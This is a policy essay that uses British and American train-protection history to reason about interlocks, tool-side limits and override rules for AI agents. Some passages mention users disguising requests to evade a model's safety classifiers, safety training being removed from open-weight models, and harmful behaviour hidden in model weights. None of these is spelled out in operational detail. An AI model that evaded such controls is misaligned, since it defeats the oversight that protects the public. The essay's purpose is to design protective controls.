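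The inquiry's 2008 deadline for full ATP, which never became law, applied only to routes where trains exceed 160 km/h (about 100 mph). The threshold made engineering sense because at around that speed even TPWS+ begins to have too little distance to stop a train.

Several things then held ETCS back, including concern about capacity. In 2002 the Commission for Integrated Transport, which advised the government, argued that the simplest version of the European system would reduce the number of trains on busy high-speed lines. In that version a train receives new instructions only when it passes a transponder, so if a signal clears just after the train has begun to brake for it, the train may have to keep slowing until it reaches the next one. The commission feared that travellers would switch to the roads and that more people would die overall. The industry made a similar point in a report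 that April, and the minister asked the Health and Safety Commission to review the costs and the timetable.

European law required ERTMS in Britain, but for most lines the requirement applied upon construction, upgrading or renewal rather than by a fixed date. Signalling can last for decades, so ETCS was likely to spread as slowly as AWS had. Divided ownership of track and trains also made planning harder.

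TPWS also weakened the case for ETCS, because it was cheaper and had already provided most of the safety benefit. Without TPWS, network-wide ATP would have cost about £4.4 million per death prevented, even if deaths from SPADs had continued at the rate of the late 1990s. If TPWS had already prevented 80 per cent of those deaths, ATP could prevent only the remaining fifth, and each would cost about £22 million to prevent, more than eight times the official value of £2.65 million. If SPADs had caused a more typical three deaths a year before TPWS, the figure would have been over £60 million.

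The expectation of ETCS could also discourage improvements to TPWS. In a letter about Bletchley Junction, ORR (2023) explained why it is hard to control train speeds with signals never designed for that purpose. Trains of different lengths, weights and braking power share the same tracks, so the signalling has to allow for the worst case, and changing the TPWS settings can delay trains or create other hazards. ORR said the effective solution would come with ETCS or another form of speed supervision in the cab, and that there was "nothing reasonably practicable in the interim". That may have been right for Bletchley, but an interim can last a very long time, and a railway that rejects each small improvement because a better system is coming may end up without the improvements or the better system.

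Progress has been slow since. In 2018 trains began running automatically, under ETCS protection, through the Thameslink tunnels in central London. Engineers are now fitting ETCS to the East Coast Main Line between London and Stoke tunnel, just south of Grantham. The railway still plans to fit ETCS to every main-line route eventually, and the regulator expects TPWS to remain in use for many more years.

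### The collision at Elstow

On 19 June 2026, a London-bound train from Corby ran into the back of a stationary train near Elstow, about 2.5 miles south of Bedford. The collision killed the driver of the Corby train and injured more than 160 of the estimated 257 people on the two trains. RAIB published an interim report on 1 October, and Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow* (2026) describes it in detail.

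The train in front, from Nottingham, had stopped after its emergency brake came on automatically. The signal behind it, WH154, correctly turned red to protect it. Video from the Corby train shows that the signal was red as the train approached and passed it. The Corby train was travelling at about 58 mph as it passed the signal, and was accelerating. It had reached about 76 mph when the driver first braked, around ten seconds before the impact, and it hit the Nottingham train at about 50 mph.

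RAIB has not yet explained why the Corby train passed the signal. In June, the investigators traced the first train's unexpected stop to a fault in its AWS equipment, but could not say what indication AWS had given the driver of the second train. *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings* (Hutchinson, 2026) also mentions alarms that went unrecognised.

The drivers' union Aslef says that this stretch of line had no TPWS. The Morning Star's *Driver past red signal at 76mph moments before hitting back of train* quotes its general secretary, Dave Calfe, as telling reporters that "this accident would not have happened" if the railway had installed it. Aslef represents the dead driver's colleagues and has campaigned on the question. That is no reason to disbelieve the union, but its statement isn't an investigator's finding, and Black Cat Radio's account of the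 interim report does not mention TPWS. It is therefore still unconfirmed whether WH154 had TPWS, what the equipment did if so, and whether TPWS would have prevented the collision.

The line had not received ETCS either, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet. Trains on it run faster than the inquiry's threshold of 160 km/h. RailAdvent's *Report released following Bedfordshire near miss* (2026) describes one travelling at 174 km/h when it nearly hit a van a few miles farther south in September 2025. If Britain had adopted the inquiry's rule and applied it to every route where trains now exceed the threshold, this main line would have needed full ATP.

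### Was it right to install TPWS first?

Installing the partial system, TPWS, first was probably the right decision on balance. The full system, ETCS, was not ready in 1999, and insisting on it would have left most trains with only the older warning system, AWS, for years. If deaths from trains passing red signals would otherwise have continued at the rate of the late 1990s, and TPWS prevented 80 per cent of them, it saved about 150 lives between 2004 and 2025. If the rate would otherwise have been three deaths a year, it saved nearer 50. Britain got this benefit early, at a price that both the industry and the government would accept.

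Critics can fairly reply that Britain had another option besides TPWS in 2003 or ETCS much later. The inquiry wanted TPWS first and then full protection on the fast lines, where TPWS is weakest. Britain carried out the first stage and postponed the second. Each time officials considered the second stage on its own, its cost looked large for the small risk that remained. If they had decided on both stages together in 1999, they could have compared the total cost with the total benefit.

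That comparison might still have gone against ETCS. A poor return on the second stage is a good reason to spend the money elsewhere, and a government isn't obliged to install a more expensive system because an earlier inquiry expected one. But the calculation covers the average line, and the remaining risk varies between lines. A busy route with trains above 100 mph may justify full protection even if a quiet branch line does not.

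### Screening the most dangerous uses of AI first

A legislature could take a similar approach to AI. It could require an interlock only where a single wrong action might kill people or cut off an essential service, and leave the other high-risk systems with logs, human oversight and a stop button. Or it could require an interlock on every high-risk system that takes actions an interlock can block. That broader rule would still leave out software that sorts job applications.

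Suppose there are 1,000 such systems, and 100 of them account for 80 per cent of the expected harm. As before, an interlock costs £2 million to develop, plus £50,000 for each existing system or £5,000 for each new one. Installing it on all 1,000 would prevent harm worth £40 million.

| Systems covered | Harm prevented | Cost if already installed | Cost if new |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 most dangerous | £32 million | £7 million | £2.5 million |
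| The other 900 | £8 million | £45 million | £4.5 million |

For systems already installed, the result resembles the British one. The first stage is well worth its cost, but the second costs more than five times the value of its benefits. For new systems, both stages are worth their cost, so a law that at first covered only the most dangerous uses would give up worthwhile protection on the rest.

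Choosing the most dangerous uses is also harder than choosing signals. Junctions stay in place, and the railway had years of SPAD records showing which signals drivers most often passed at danger. An AI system's most dangerous use can change when its provider updates the model or its deployer connects it to a new tool, so a list of covered uses would need regular revision, perhaps every year.

Some people will also look for gaps in the controls on an AI system, whereas a tired train driver doesn't seek out a signal without TPWS. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack, for example, will look for a way of asking that the classifiers don't recognise. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 cover a few dangerous subjects, and their value depends partly on how easily a user can disguise a request about one of those subjects as something else. If screening stops 80 per cent of dangerous requests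 in the first month, it may stop a smaller share by the sixth as attackers find ways around it. The railway comparison is much closer for an AI controller on a gas main, because nobody is trying to get around its controls in normal operation, although anyone who broke into the system could still attack it.

### Expiry dates for interim rules

The ten-year limit on TPWS was only an inquiry's recommendation, and no one faced any consequences when it ran out in 2009. A legislature that wants an interim rule for AI to be temporary could put an expiry date in the law itself. That date should end the permission to rely on the partial control alone, not the duty to have that control. If the duty to have TPWS had lapsed in 2009, the railway could have switched it off with nothing better to replace it on most lines.

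A law could require interlocks from 2028 on AI systems that control gas and electricity equipment, and let other high-risk systems run with only a log and a stop button until the end of 2031. Those other systems would then need interlocks too, unless the regulator published reasons for an extension. The reasons should include how many dangerous actions the interim controls had failed to stop and a new estimate of what an interlock would cost. An operator that wanted more time would have to supply the evidence, whereas in Britain the supporters of full ATP had to argue for it again each time.

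If the full control is not ready by a fixed date, companies may rush in something unreliable, or the legislature may move the date. Sometimes an extension would be right. A cost of £22 million per death prevented in 2009 would have given a British minister good reason to keep TPWS on the slower lines, but less reason to keep it where trains exceed 100 mph.

The law could make the later decision easier, at little cost, by requiring from the start that every new high-risk system that operates equipment or moves money send its actions through a single point where someone could later insert an interlock. Providers would not have to build the interlock yet. If the regulator decided in 2031 that the remaining systems needed one, most of the 900 in the example could add it for closer to £5,000 than £50,000, and the case for the second stage would not depend on how well the first had worked.

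## Making equipment work across different owners

Requiring a single point for an interlock is fairly easy when one company owns the whole system, but American railways are seldom like that. Seven large freight companies own about two-thirds of the track, but goods often have to travel beyond any one company's lines, so railroads trade the right to run trains on each other's track, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Amtrak, the national passenger operator, has the right to use freight lines, and most commuter railroads use somebody else's track for at least part of their service.

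The railroad that owns the track is the host, and a railroad that runs trains over it is a tenant. ATP needs equipment from both, because the host supplies the limits and the brakes are on the tenant's train. The 2008 Act therefore required interoperability. Under the definition in the U.S. Code (2008), both railroads' locomotives must be able to communicate with the PTC system and respond to its commands, even while a train crosses from one company's track to another's without stopping.

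### Why one unequipped train matters

Suppose a passenger train with PTC and a freight train without it approach each other on a single track. PTC can stop the passenger train at a red signal, but nothing will automatically brake the freight train if its driver misses one. The passengers are then in danger even though their own railroad has paid for protection.

This weakened the case for a railroad to act alone. The Congressional Research Service says the cost of also equipping freight locomotives was reportedly one reason the line at Chatsworth had no automatic system before the 2008 collision.

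After the Act, the sharpest dispute concerned small railroads that run a few miles along a large company's main line to hand over wagons. The onboard equipment costs about $55,000, which is minor for a new $2 million locomotive but not for the $75,000 used ones that some small railroads run. The small railroads' association asked for an exemption and proposed that dispatchers keep the track clear ahead of each unequipped train. The large railroads and the unions objected.

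The Federal Railroad Administration reviewed seven years of records, covering 3,312 accidents that PTC might have prevented. Only two involved both a large railroad's train and a small railroad's train. Equipping only the large railroad's train would have prevented one, and the other was a low-speed rear-end collision of a kind PTC cannot prevent. The agency also feared that the expense of equipping small railroads' trains would push some rural freight onto the roads. It therefore allowed small railroads to run unequipped trains, mostly on lines without regular passenger services. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) limits these trains to four a day and, from the end of 2020, to 20 miles per trip.

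This was a reasonable compromise. If all drivers make mistakes equally often, four unequipped trains in every 100 leave about 4 per cent of the original risk.

For everyone else, the regulator put the host railroad in charge. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Revised Positive Train Control Guidance Regarding Interoperability Testing, Operations and Maintenance Manuals* (2018) explains that the host obtains certification for the system and must turn away any train that cannot work with it, unless an exception applies. The tenant railroad must follow the host's safety plan and provide evidence that its equipment is compatible.

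### One train across a boundary

A freight train may start on its own railroad's track and continue onto a host railroad's. Before it leaves, its onboard computer needs information about the locomotive and the route, including data from every railroad whose track the train will use.

The computer must start using the host's data before the train reaches the boundary. The freight train in the European Railway Agency's example needed 2,189 metres to stop from 100 km/h. If the host has a red signal 500 metres past the boundary, that train must begin responding to it almost 1.7 kilometres before the boundary.

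At least five things have to match. Reports by GAO in 2015 and GAO in 2019 describe difficulties with all of them.

| What must match | Why | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | The train has to receive the host's transmissions | Amtrak and freight railroads found possible interference between their radios north of New Haven |
| Messages | The railroads' office computers have to exchange limits and permissions | About 20 boundaries on the Northeast Corridor still needed work in June 2019 |
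| Track database | It describes more than 200 characteristics of the track and the equipment beside it | Locomotive computers had too little memory for several large railroads' data |
| Software version | Both railroads' equipment has to treat a command in the same way | Railroads using the same supplier could have different versions |
| Identity checks | An outsider must not be able to send a false command | Encryption planned for December 2018 was still in the laboratory in mid-2019 |

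The memory problem kept the largest freight railroads from using PTC on one another's lines. An interim fix arrived in March 2019, seven months late. Some boundary problems lasted longer. GAO reported in April 2020 that certain railroads would use manual procedures at boundaries until the software was ready.

At the end of March 2019, more than ten years after the Act, 38 of the 227 host-tenant pairs required to be interoperable were so, or 17 per cent. By the end of that year, about 38 per cent of 218 pairs were. These percentages somewhat understate progress, because a pair counted only when the tenant was using PTC on all of the host's required track. Work had begun on nearly all the other pairs.

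### Two main systems and a few suppliers

In 2015, 40 railroads had to install PTC. One large freight railroad told GAO that it had to decide which of its 260 tenant railroads needed the equipment, and by May it had identified four. Some small railroads complained that their host railroads had given them little guidance on whether or when to equip their trains. The regulator declined to intervene because it considered this a commercial matter between private companies.

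Most of the lines required to have automatic train protection use the Interoperable Electronic Train Management System (I-ETMS), whose standards the four largest freight railroads developed together. Amtrak's line between Boston and Washington uses the Advanced Civil Speed Enforcement System (ACSES). A locomotive equipped only for I-ETMS cannot use ACSES, so where trains with different systems share a line, railroads planned to install both systems either on the locomotives or beside the track.

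Railroads that used the same system could still have incompatible equipment. ACSES had no common specification, and several suppliers had adapted it to railroads' existing signalling. I-ETMS was more uniform, but each host and tenant still had to test their equipment together. In Chicago, which handles a quarter of the country's rail freight, one commuter line alternates between its own track and track owned by four hosts, so its operator had to arrange the work with all four.

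Few companies did this work. GAO counted two suppliers of office servers, two of onboard computers and three of trackside equipment. One small railroad could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large railroad stepped in, and a commuter railroad reported that some costs had tripled.

Having few suppliers probably made the equipment easier to standardise, but it also meant one fault could affect many railroads. In the year or so before GAO's 2015 report, laboratory tests found two safety-critical defects in the onboard software, and railroads suspended trials on trains in regular service.

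### Radio frequencies and antenna sites

PTC also depended on radio frequencies, some of which belonged to businesses outside the rail industry. The large freight railroads formed a company, PTC-220, to buy radio licences around 220 MHz, and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reassign more frequencies to them. Businesses that had bought some of those frequencies at auction thought it unfair to lose them and argued that the railroads could lease what they needed. The railroads replied that the owners could charge them high prices, because PTC needed those particular frequencies.

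Many commuter railroads belong to state or local governments, which may also struggle to outbid private companies for radio frequencies. In April 2015, more than half of commuter railroads still lacked the frequencies they needed.

The antennas caused a separate delay. Federal law requires a review of how new radio poles affect the environment and historic sites, including places of religious importance to Native American tribes. In 2013 the FCC learned that freight railroads had put up about 10,000 poles without this review, and asked them to stop building. The following year it introduced a quicker procedure and let the railroads use the existing poles, and the railroads agreed to create a $10 million fund for preservation work. Railroads told GAO that they had lost at least a year. They were partly at fault, but tens of thousands of antennas would have overwhelmed the old procedure even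 if the railroads had followed it from the start.

### Why the early standards did not settle the matter

Railroads recognised the need for compatible equipment long before the 2008 Act. In the mid-1980s, the American and Canadian railway associations began work on a common design, the Advanced Train Control Systems. Suppliers, railroads and the regulator wrote detailed specifications so that trains could cross from one railroad to another and many companies could make the parts.

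But no law required anyone to buy the equipment, and the railroads considered it too expensive. Burlington Northern tested a rival system on 250 miles of track in Minnesota from 1987 to 1993, then worked with Union Pacific on another. GAO attributes the failure of both systems to cost and immature technology.

The joint programme in Illinois had public money and a more specific aim. The regulator, Amtrak, the state, Union Pacific and the railroads' association set out to create one open design and install it on a line where Amtrak wanted to run trains at 110 miles per hour. The programme also failed, and the Federal Railroad Administration conceded that the promised interoperability standards had "proved elusive".

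By the time Congress was considering the 2008 bill, the four largest railroads had all chosen core technology from the same supplier, Wabtec, and they made their versions more alike as the bill advanced. The early specifications had failed mainly for lack of customers. The legal requirement created customers and gave the railroads a reason to finish, but the industry still had to do the missing engineering, and by 2015 it had completed only 27 of 34 interoperability standards.

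### Europe's central specification

Europe began with a common standard, ETCS, which was supposed to replace the separate protection systems that national railways already had. High-speed trains linking Paris, Brussels, Cologne and Amsterdam had to carry equipment for as many as seven of these systems. GAO notes that the main purpose of the European programme was to make travel and trade across borders easier, not to improve safety, and warns that this makes it hard to compare with PTC.

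But engineers continued to correct the specification and add functions while countries were already installing earlier versions. A train with the version called Baseline 3 can use lines built for Baseline 2, but a Baseline 2 train cannot use a line that relies on the newer functions. Countries also chose different options within the specification, so European rules now require checks that a type of train works with the ETCS equipment on each network it will use. Until every line has ETCS, a train that crosses a border may also need the national systems.

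A central specification reduced the number of designs but did not remove the need for testing. It is probably still the better starting point where many suppliers compete, as long as somebody decides how long old versions must keep working.

### Who should hold an AI interlock?

AI agents also work across systems with different owners. Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. One company trained the model, another runs it in a data centre, and a bank carries out the payments. Each can block part of the process, but none can see all of it.

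| Party | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model and its classifiers | Which invoices are genuine |
| Cloud host | The computers and network connections | Whether a permitted message is a sensible one |
| Deployer (the manufacturer) | The agent's instructions and passwords | Whether the provider has changed the model |
| Tool owner (the bank) | Whether a payment goes through | What the agent has done at other banks |

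The tool owner is like the host railroad and should normally operate the interlock. A bank, for example, can do this because every payment has to pass through its system, whichever model requested it and however badly the agent behaves. The deployer should set the limits, because it knows what the agent is supposed to do, and should give the bank a reliable way to identify the agent. The railway guidance similarly has the host refuse incompatible trains and the tenant supply evidence.

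This arrangement has a gap when an agent uses several tools. If three banks each enforce a limit of £2,000 a day, the agent can still pay out £6,000 a day. Only the deployer can enforce a single limit across all three, so the deployer needs its own control outside the agent.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility differently, placing its main duties on providers and deployers. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs. A bank that only receives an agent's instructions does not clearly belong in any of these groups. If the Act's standards called for an interlock on the agent, the bank might have no duty to provide the connection the interlock needs to work.

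Giving tool owners the power to refuse agents could also harm competition. In 2018, the Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about PTC, that a host railroad could change its system and force its tenants to buy new equipment, though it knew of no complaints. Software companies may have a stronger motive to exclude competitors, because a company that owns a popular tool often sells an agent too. A law could reduce this risk by requiring tool owners to publish their safety conditions and apply them equally to their own agents.

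### Standards for agents

In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards to support the AI Act, on subjects including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once the Commission formally accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The standards were due in April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until that October. The delay was one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

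These standards should help a provider show that it has managed its risks. They were not meant to define the messages one company's agent uses to request permission to act from another company's system. Europe could therefore finish all of them and still lack common messages like those in I-ETMS.

Companies have gone further on their own. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and use tools, in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft later adopted it. Connecting each of 100 agents to each of 100 tools could take 10,000 separate pieces of software without a common protocol, but only 200 implementations of a shared one, one for each agent and tool.

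The protocol does much less to restrict what an agent may do. In the versions published in 2025, checking an agent's authorisation was optional. A tool could carry a label warning that it might destroy data, but the specification treated such labels as hints and advised against trusting them unless the tool came from a trusted source. It also acknowledged that the protocol could not enforce its own security principles. A comparable railway standard would specify the radio and message format but let each company decide whether to connect the equipment to the brakes.

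Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, comes closer to a movement authority. The customer digitally signs a record of what the agent may buy, which can include a maximum price, and the businesses handling the payment can check that record. This works well for purchases because price and quantity are easy to state. A permission to "reorganise the customer files" would be much harder to write in a form that another company's computer could check.

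Regulators could build on these protocols instead of starting again. The most useful additions would be a verified identity for each agent, a limit that the tool can check, and a rule for what happens when the two sides use different versions. Refusing the action would be the safe default when versions differ, although it would stop some legitimate work after every badly managed update.

Lawmakers should also look for legal obstacles like those that held up the antenna sites. For example, if several companies have to share records of what an agent did, privacy law may restrict the exchange because the records may contain personal data. It would be better to settle whether the companies can share them before thousands of systems depend on the exchange.

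### Open-weight models as unequipped trains

An open-weight model is one that people can download and run on their own computers. Anthropic can put classifiers around Fable 5 because customers send their requests to computers Anthropic controls. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave such classifiers out. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo this with further training.

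The model is then like a train without PTC, but its share of the risk may be much larger than its share of use. If 4 trains in 100 lack PTC, they carry about 4 per cent of the risk, because their drivers are no more likely than others to miss a signal. People who want help with a cyberattack will deliberately choose a model without controls, so if 4 per cent of use takes place without classifiers, it could include most of the malicious use.

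A model's origin can also matter, particularly in infrastructure, because a developer could hide harmful behaviour in the weights and a buyer might not find it. Replacing the model later could be expensive, since a business builds more software around a model the longer it uses it. But a model's country of origin does not determine whether it runs behind a control. An electricity company that gave a domestic open model unrestricted access to its switches would be no better protected against the model's mistakes than if the model were foreign.

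The case for open-weight models is also strong. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine the model directly, and small businesses get an alternative to a few large suppliers. Nobody can withdraw the copy a company already has, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access for almost three weeks in June 2026. An open-weight model can also make an interlock easier to maintain, because the deployer decides when the model changes and can test the new version with the interlock before switching.

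A law can keep many of these benefits by putting the control at the tool. There is a precedent in American railway rules, which require the host to stop trains from straying off unequipped track onto a line where trains run faster than 90 miles per hour. The host can use a derail, a device that forces a train off the rails before it reaches the main line, whether or not the train has PTC. A pressure limiter on a gas main or a payment limit at a bank would likewise work with any model, open or closed.

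That solution does not work when the model's answer is itself dangerous. If someone asks an open-weight model on a private computer how to make a biological weapon, there is no tool owner to refuse the request. Legislators would have to address that risk before the developer releases the weights, for example by requiring tests of what the model can do with its safeguards removed. They could not rely on a recall, because the developer cannot retrieve the copies.

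## Overrides and switched-off equipment

A train can carry all the required equipment and still run without protection if someone has overridden the equipment or switched it off. Railways have to permit this because the equipment sometimes breaks down or brakes a train where stopping is dangerous.

A driver can forestall an intervention, usually by pressing a button or moving a lever before the brakes apply, which prevents that one brake application. Once the brakes have applied, the driver can reset the equipment to release them so that the train can go on. Isolation, which American railways call cutting out, switches the equipment off until somebody restores it, so it also removes protection against every later mistake. Forestalling and resetting affect only a single event, which the driver at least knows about.

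### The permissive feature

In June 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated American railways, ordered 49 of them to install automatic train stops or train control. Its specification left out the railways' "permissive feature", which lets an alert driver prevent automatic braking at a stop signal and proceed under the operating rules. The commissioners had unanimously agreed that the feature was dangerous.

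The railways asked the Interstate Commerce Commission to restore the feature that let a driver prevent an automatic stop. They argued that automatically stopping a long freight train was not always necessary and could be unsafe, and their employees' representatives agreed. At hearings in May 1924, almost every operating officer supported the feature. The Commission restored it that July, according to the trade journal report *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924). A railway could now choose between a device that always stopped the train and that the crew could then reset, and one that let the driver prevent the stop "if alert".

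The majority relied partly on two lines that already used the permissive feature, the Chicago & Eastern Illinois since 1914 and the Chesapeake & Ohio since 1917. Neither had recorded a case of the feature harming safety, but this was weak evidence because the two installations together covered less than 200 miles. In the two years to March 1924, the Commission had investigated 27 collisions on automatically signalled lines in which a driver had missed or disregarded a signal. The country had about 41,500 miles of such line, so there was roughly one of these collisions a year for every 3,000 miles. At that rate, the two installations would probably have had none in ten years, even without a train stop.

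Commissioner Esch dissented, and two colleagues joined him. He wrote that manual control "nullifies the essential purpose of the automatic device", because it lets a driver run past a stop signal on his own judgement. One of the railways' chief witnesses had conceded that manual control was desirable for operations but not for safety. Esch also wrote that if a faulty device stopped a train in a tunnel or on a bridge, the driver could break a seal in the cab and cut the device out, which would leave visible evidence that he had done so.

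Commissioner McManamy replied for the majority that drivers rarely disobey a signal they have seen and understood. Those who pass a signal usually do so because they are distracted or ill, or because smoke or fog hides it. A driver who has missed the signal will not operate the forestalling lever, so the device will still stop the train. McManamy also warned that letting a machine share control of a heavy freight train on a steep gradient "invites disaster", because braking such a train takes great skill. The Commission could ban the permissive feature again if it worked badly in practice.

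His argument depends on the lever proving that the driver is paying attention. If a driver can move it without thinking, the device will fail to stop some trains whose drivers are not paying attention.

The change strongly affected what railways bought. *Train Control Progress in 1925* (1926) reports that many had considered the plain train stop impractical on busy lines until the Commission allowed the permissive feature. By January 1926, 31 of the 45 railways still under the first order had chosen a train stop, and the other 14 had chosen equipment that also controlled speed. The plain stop was cheaper. One version cost an estimated $530 per locomotive, while similar equipment with speed control cost $1,300 to $2,500.

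The change also caused some delay, as Esch had predicted. The law gave railways two years' notice of any order. In May 1925 a federal court held that it was unfair to call the new wording a mere amendment, and the court barred the government from prosecuting the Delaware & Hudson until July 1926.

### Cancelling warnings by habit

The Atlantic Coast Line put an acknowledging lever on each side of the cab, one for the driver and one for the fireman, to prevent what *Train Control Progress in 1925* calls "habitual or sub-conscious use" of the release. One person's reflex would then no longer be enough, unless the two fell into the habit together. The arrangement does not work for a driver who is alone.

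When the Automatic Warning System (AWS) came into use, British drivers had one button for cancelling its warnings. The horn is the same for yellow and red signals. On a busy line with signals 1,200 metres apart, a driver following another train at 60 mph may hear it every 45 seconds, or 80 times an hour. Nearly all these warnings are for yellow signals, so the driver learns to press the button as soon as the horn sounds, even when the signal is red. A black-and-yellow disc in the cab then reminds the driver of the cancelled warning, but it also looks the same for both colours.

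At Ladbroke Grove in 1999, the local train's data recorder showed that the driver had acknowledged the AWS warning at the red signal and then kept going. An acknowledgement can prove only that the driver is awake and able to press a button. McManamy was right that a device of this kind catches a driver who has collapsed, but it is much less useful when a driver has misread a signal and is sure of his reading.

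### Southall

In September 1997, a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall and seven people died. The train had two protective systems, and neither was working. Professor John Uff's *Southall Rail Accident Inquiry Report* (2000) found that staff had isolated the Automatic Warning System in the leading cab because of a fault. The trial automatic train protection system was also off. Its equipment had been unreliable, driver training had gaps, and the operator, Great Western Trains, did not insist that drivers use it.

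The driver was alone in the cab of a train designed for 125 mph. He missed two warning signals before the red one, and no horn sounded at any of them. The signaller had set the route for a freight train to cross in front of him. This was normal and safe if the approaching train stopped at its signal, but the arrangements gave no extra room to a train without AWS.

Uff blamed the driver's inattention first, but he also criticised the maintenance that had failed to cure the AWS fault, the operator's management of ATP, and the lack of a rule against running trains normally with AWS isolated. From April 1978, British Rail had barred most trains from entering service with AWS isolated, and on part of its Southern Region it later required a seal on the isolating cock to hold it in the working position. But the rule about entering service did not settle what to do when equipment failed during the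 day, with passengers waiting and no spare train. Great Western Trains kept the train running, which let it keep to its timetable. A court later fined the company £1.5 million.

Each decision at Southall seemed minor at the time. AWS was only a warning system that a competent driver could manage without for a few hours, and ATP was still on trial. Nobody was responsible for noticing that both were off on the same train, or for deciding that such a train should go more slowly or carry a second person in the cab.

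### Resetting TPWS and driving on

With TPWS, drivers could no longer prevent the system from braking the train, but they could still reset it afterwards. After the equipment stops a train, the brakes stay on for about a minute. The driver must then speak to the signaller before moving, because the train may be past a red signal and heading for another train.

In the early years, some drivers released the brakes and drove on without calling anyone. The railway named these cases "reset and continue". Driving on defeats the purpose of TPWS, which stops the train short of the danger but relies on people to keep it there. The design of the cab panel contributed, since the same light flashed whether TPWS had stopped the train at a red signal or AWS had braked it because the driver was slow to press the button. A driver who thought the cause was only a late button press had no obvious reason to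 call the signaller.

The industry improved training and redesigned the panel. Newer panels have separate lights for the two systems, and after a SPAD a recorded voice tells the driver to contact the signaller. The driver still has to obey, but the new design removes an honest mistake that the first one made easy.

RAIB found that in March 2015 AWS began to brake a steam-hauled charter train near Wootton Bassett in Wiltshire, because the driver had not acknowledged a warning for a speed restriction in time. The crew wanted only to cancel that brake application and keep going, but the handiest way to do so, using the isolating cock, disabled both AWS and TPWS. The train later passed a red signal and came to rest across a main-line junction, which a high-speed train had cleared less than a minute earlier.

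### American trains without working PTC

American rules now specify what a train may do if its PTC fails or someone switches it off during a trip. The limits, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations under *PTC system use and failures*, depend on what other protection remains.

| Signalling still in use | Type of train | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| No block signals | Carrying chemicals poisonous to inhale | 30 mph |
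| No block signals | Any other | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Passenger | 59 mph |
| Block signals | Freight carrying chemicals poisonous to inhale | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Other freight | 49 mph |
| Cab signals with automatic train control | Any | 79 mph |

A passenger train slowed from 79 mph to 59 carries 44 per cent less energy into a collision, and its driver has more time to see the signals. On lines where dispatchers send their instructions only through PTC, the train must first slow to the limit for driving by sight, at most 20 mph. It may go faster only once the dispatcher has cleared all other traffic from the line ahead.

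The crew must report the failure to a designated officer of the host railroad as soon as it is safe and practicable. If the onboard equipment is at fault, the train may go no farther than the next repair point ahead that the railroad has designated. When a safety-critical part fails, the railroad must find the cause and fix the fault "without undue delay".

The rules are stricter for a train that has not yet left. Until the end of 2022, a temporary exception let trains set out even if PTC failed to start. Now they generally cannot, and the Federal Railroad Administration acknowledged in October 2024 that this could strand passengers and halt important freight. It proposed letting trains run when a fault, such as a central server failure, affects many of them at once. They would follow the limits in the table for the first 24 hours and then a limit of 20 mph. The agency had not adopted the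 proposal by July 2026.

A railroad that wants to switch PTC off for planned work needs approval from the Federal Railroad Administration. Under the 2024 proposal, the railroad would also have to show that the outage was necessary, as short as possible and timed to minimize risk, and explain how it would prevent each of the four kinds of accident that PTC is meant to prevent. The agency knew of no accident linked to the outages it had approved between 2022 and early 2024.

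Approval can be quick. On 5 December 2025, the central PTC servers of two Florida railroads, Brightline and the Florida East Coast, went down. Both railroads asked for permission to keep running and got it the same day, with conditions, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests To Operate* (2025). The public had until 19 December to comment, so outsiders could only influence later decisions. That is probably unavoidable in an emergency.

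### How often PTC fails

In 2023, PTC failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, or roughly three trains a day nationwide. These figures from the Federal Railroad Administration exclude faults in a single train's own equipment. The agency also knew of eight failures that year that each affected several trains. Two commuter railroads said their recent outages lasted about two hours.

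Whether a given number of failures is alarming or excellent could depend on the size of the network, so the regulator needs a failure rate as well as a count. To calculate one, it needs the number of attempts to start PTC and the number of miles that trains run under it. The law requires railroads to report both, as the trade magazine Railway Age pointed out in a commentary on the proposal. The commentary argued that railroads must report every failed start, including those that affect only one train.

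Railroads also have to report how often PTC cuts out and malfunctions. The Federal Register's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024) explains that they must divide these figures by cause: equipment on the train, equipment beside the track, communications, central servers, or something outside PTC. They must also report what they are doing to reduce the failures and how many times PTC probably prevented an accident. The regulator could have reduced the reports to two a year from November 2024 but kept them quarterly, because the quarterly reports helped it find stretches of track where failures were rising.

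One weakness of the total is that the Code of Federal Regulations defines a cut-out to include both equipment that disables itself and equipment that a person disables with authorisation. A rise could therefore mean that the equipment has become less reliable or that staff have become quicker to switch it off, and a regulator would respond differently to each.

Unnecessary interventions also give crews a reason to distrust the system. Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026) note in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* that PTC can seriously disrupt railroads when it stops or slows trains unnecessarily. Their model of the delays covers human error as well as hardware and software faults, and one remedy they tested was replacing a defective lead locomotive faster.

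### How much overriding to allow

Banning all overrides on a railway would sometimes create danger. A train stuck in a tunnel is not safe, particularly if there is smoke, and passengers who have waited for hours without power may climb down onto the track. Faulty equipment also has to get to a workshop. Commuter railroads told the Federal Railroad Administration that without an exception they had to send a working locomotive to fetch each passenger train with broken PTC, which delayed other trains. The agency estimated that its proposals would bring net benefits of $81.8 million over ten years, mostly by letting trains keep running. If there is no permitted way round a faulty control, staff will eventually find their own, which nobody will have tested or recorded.

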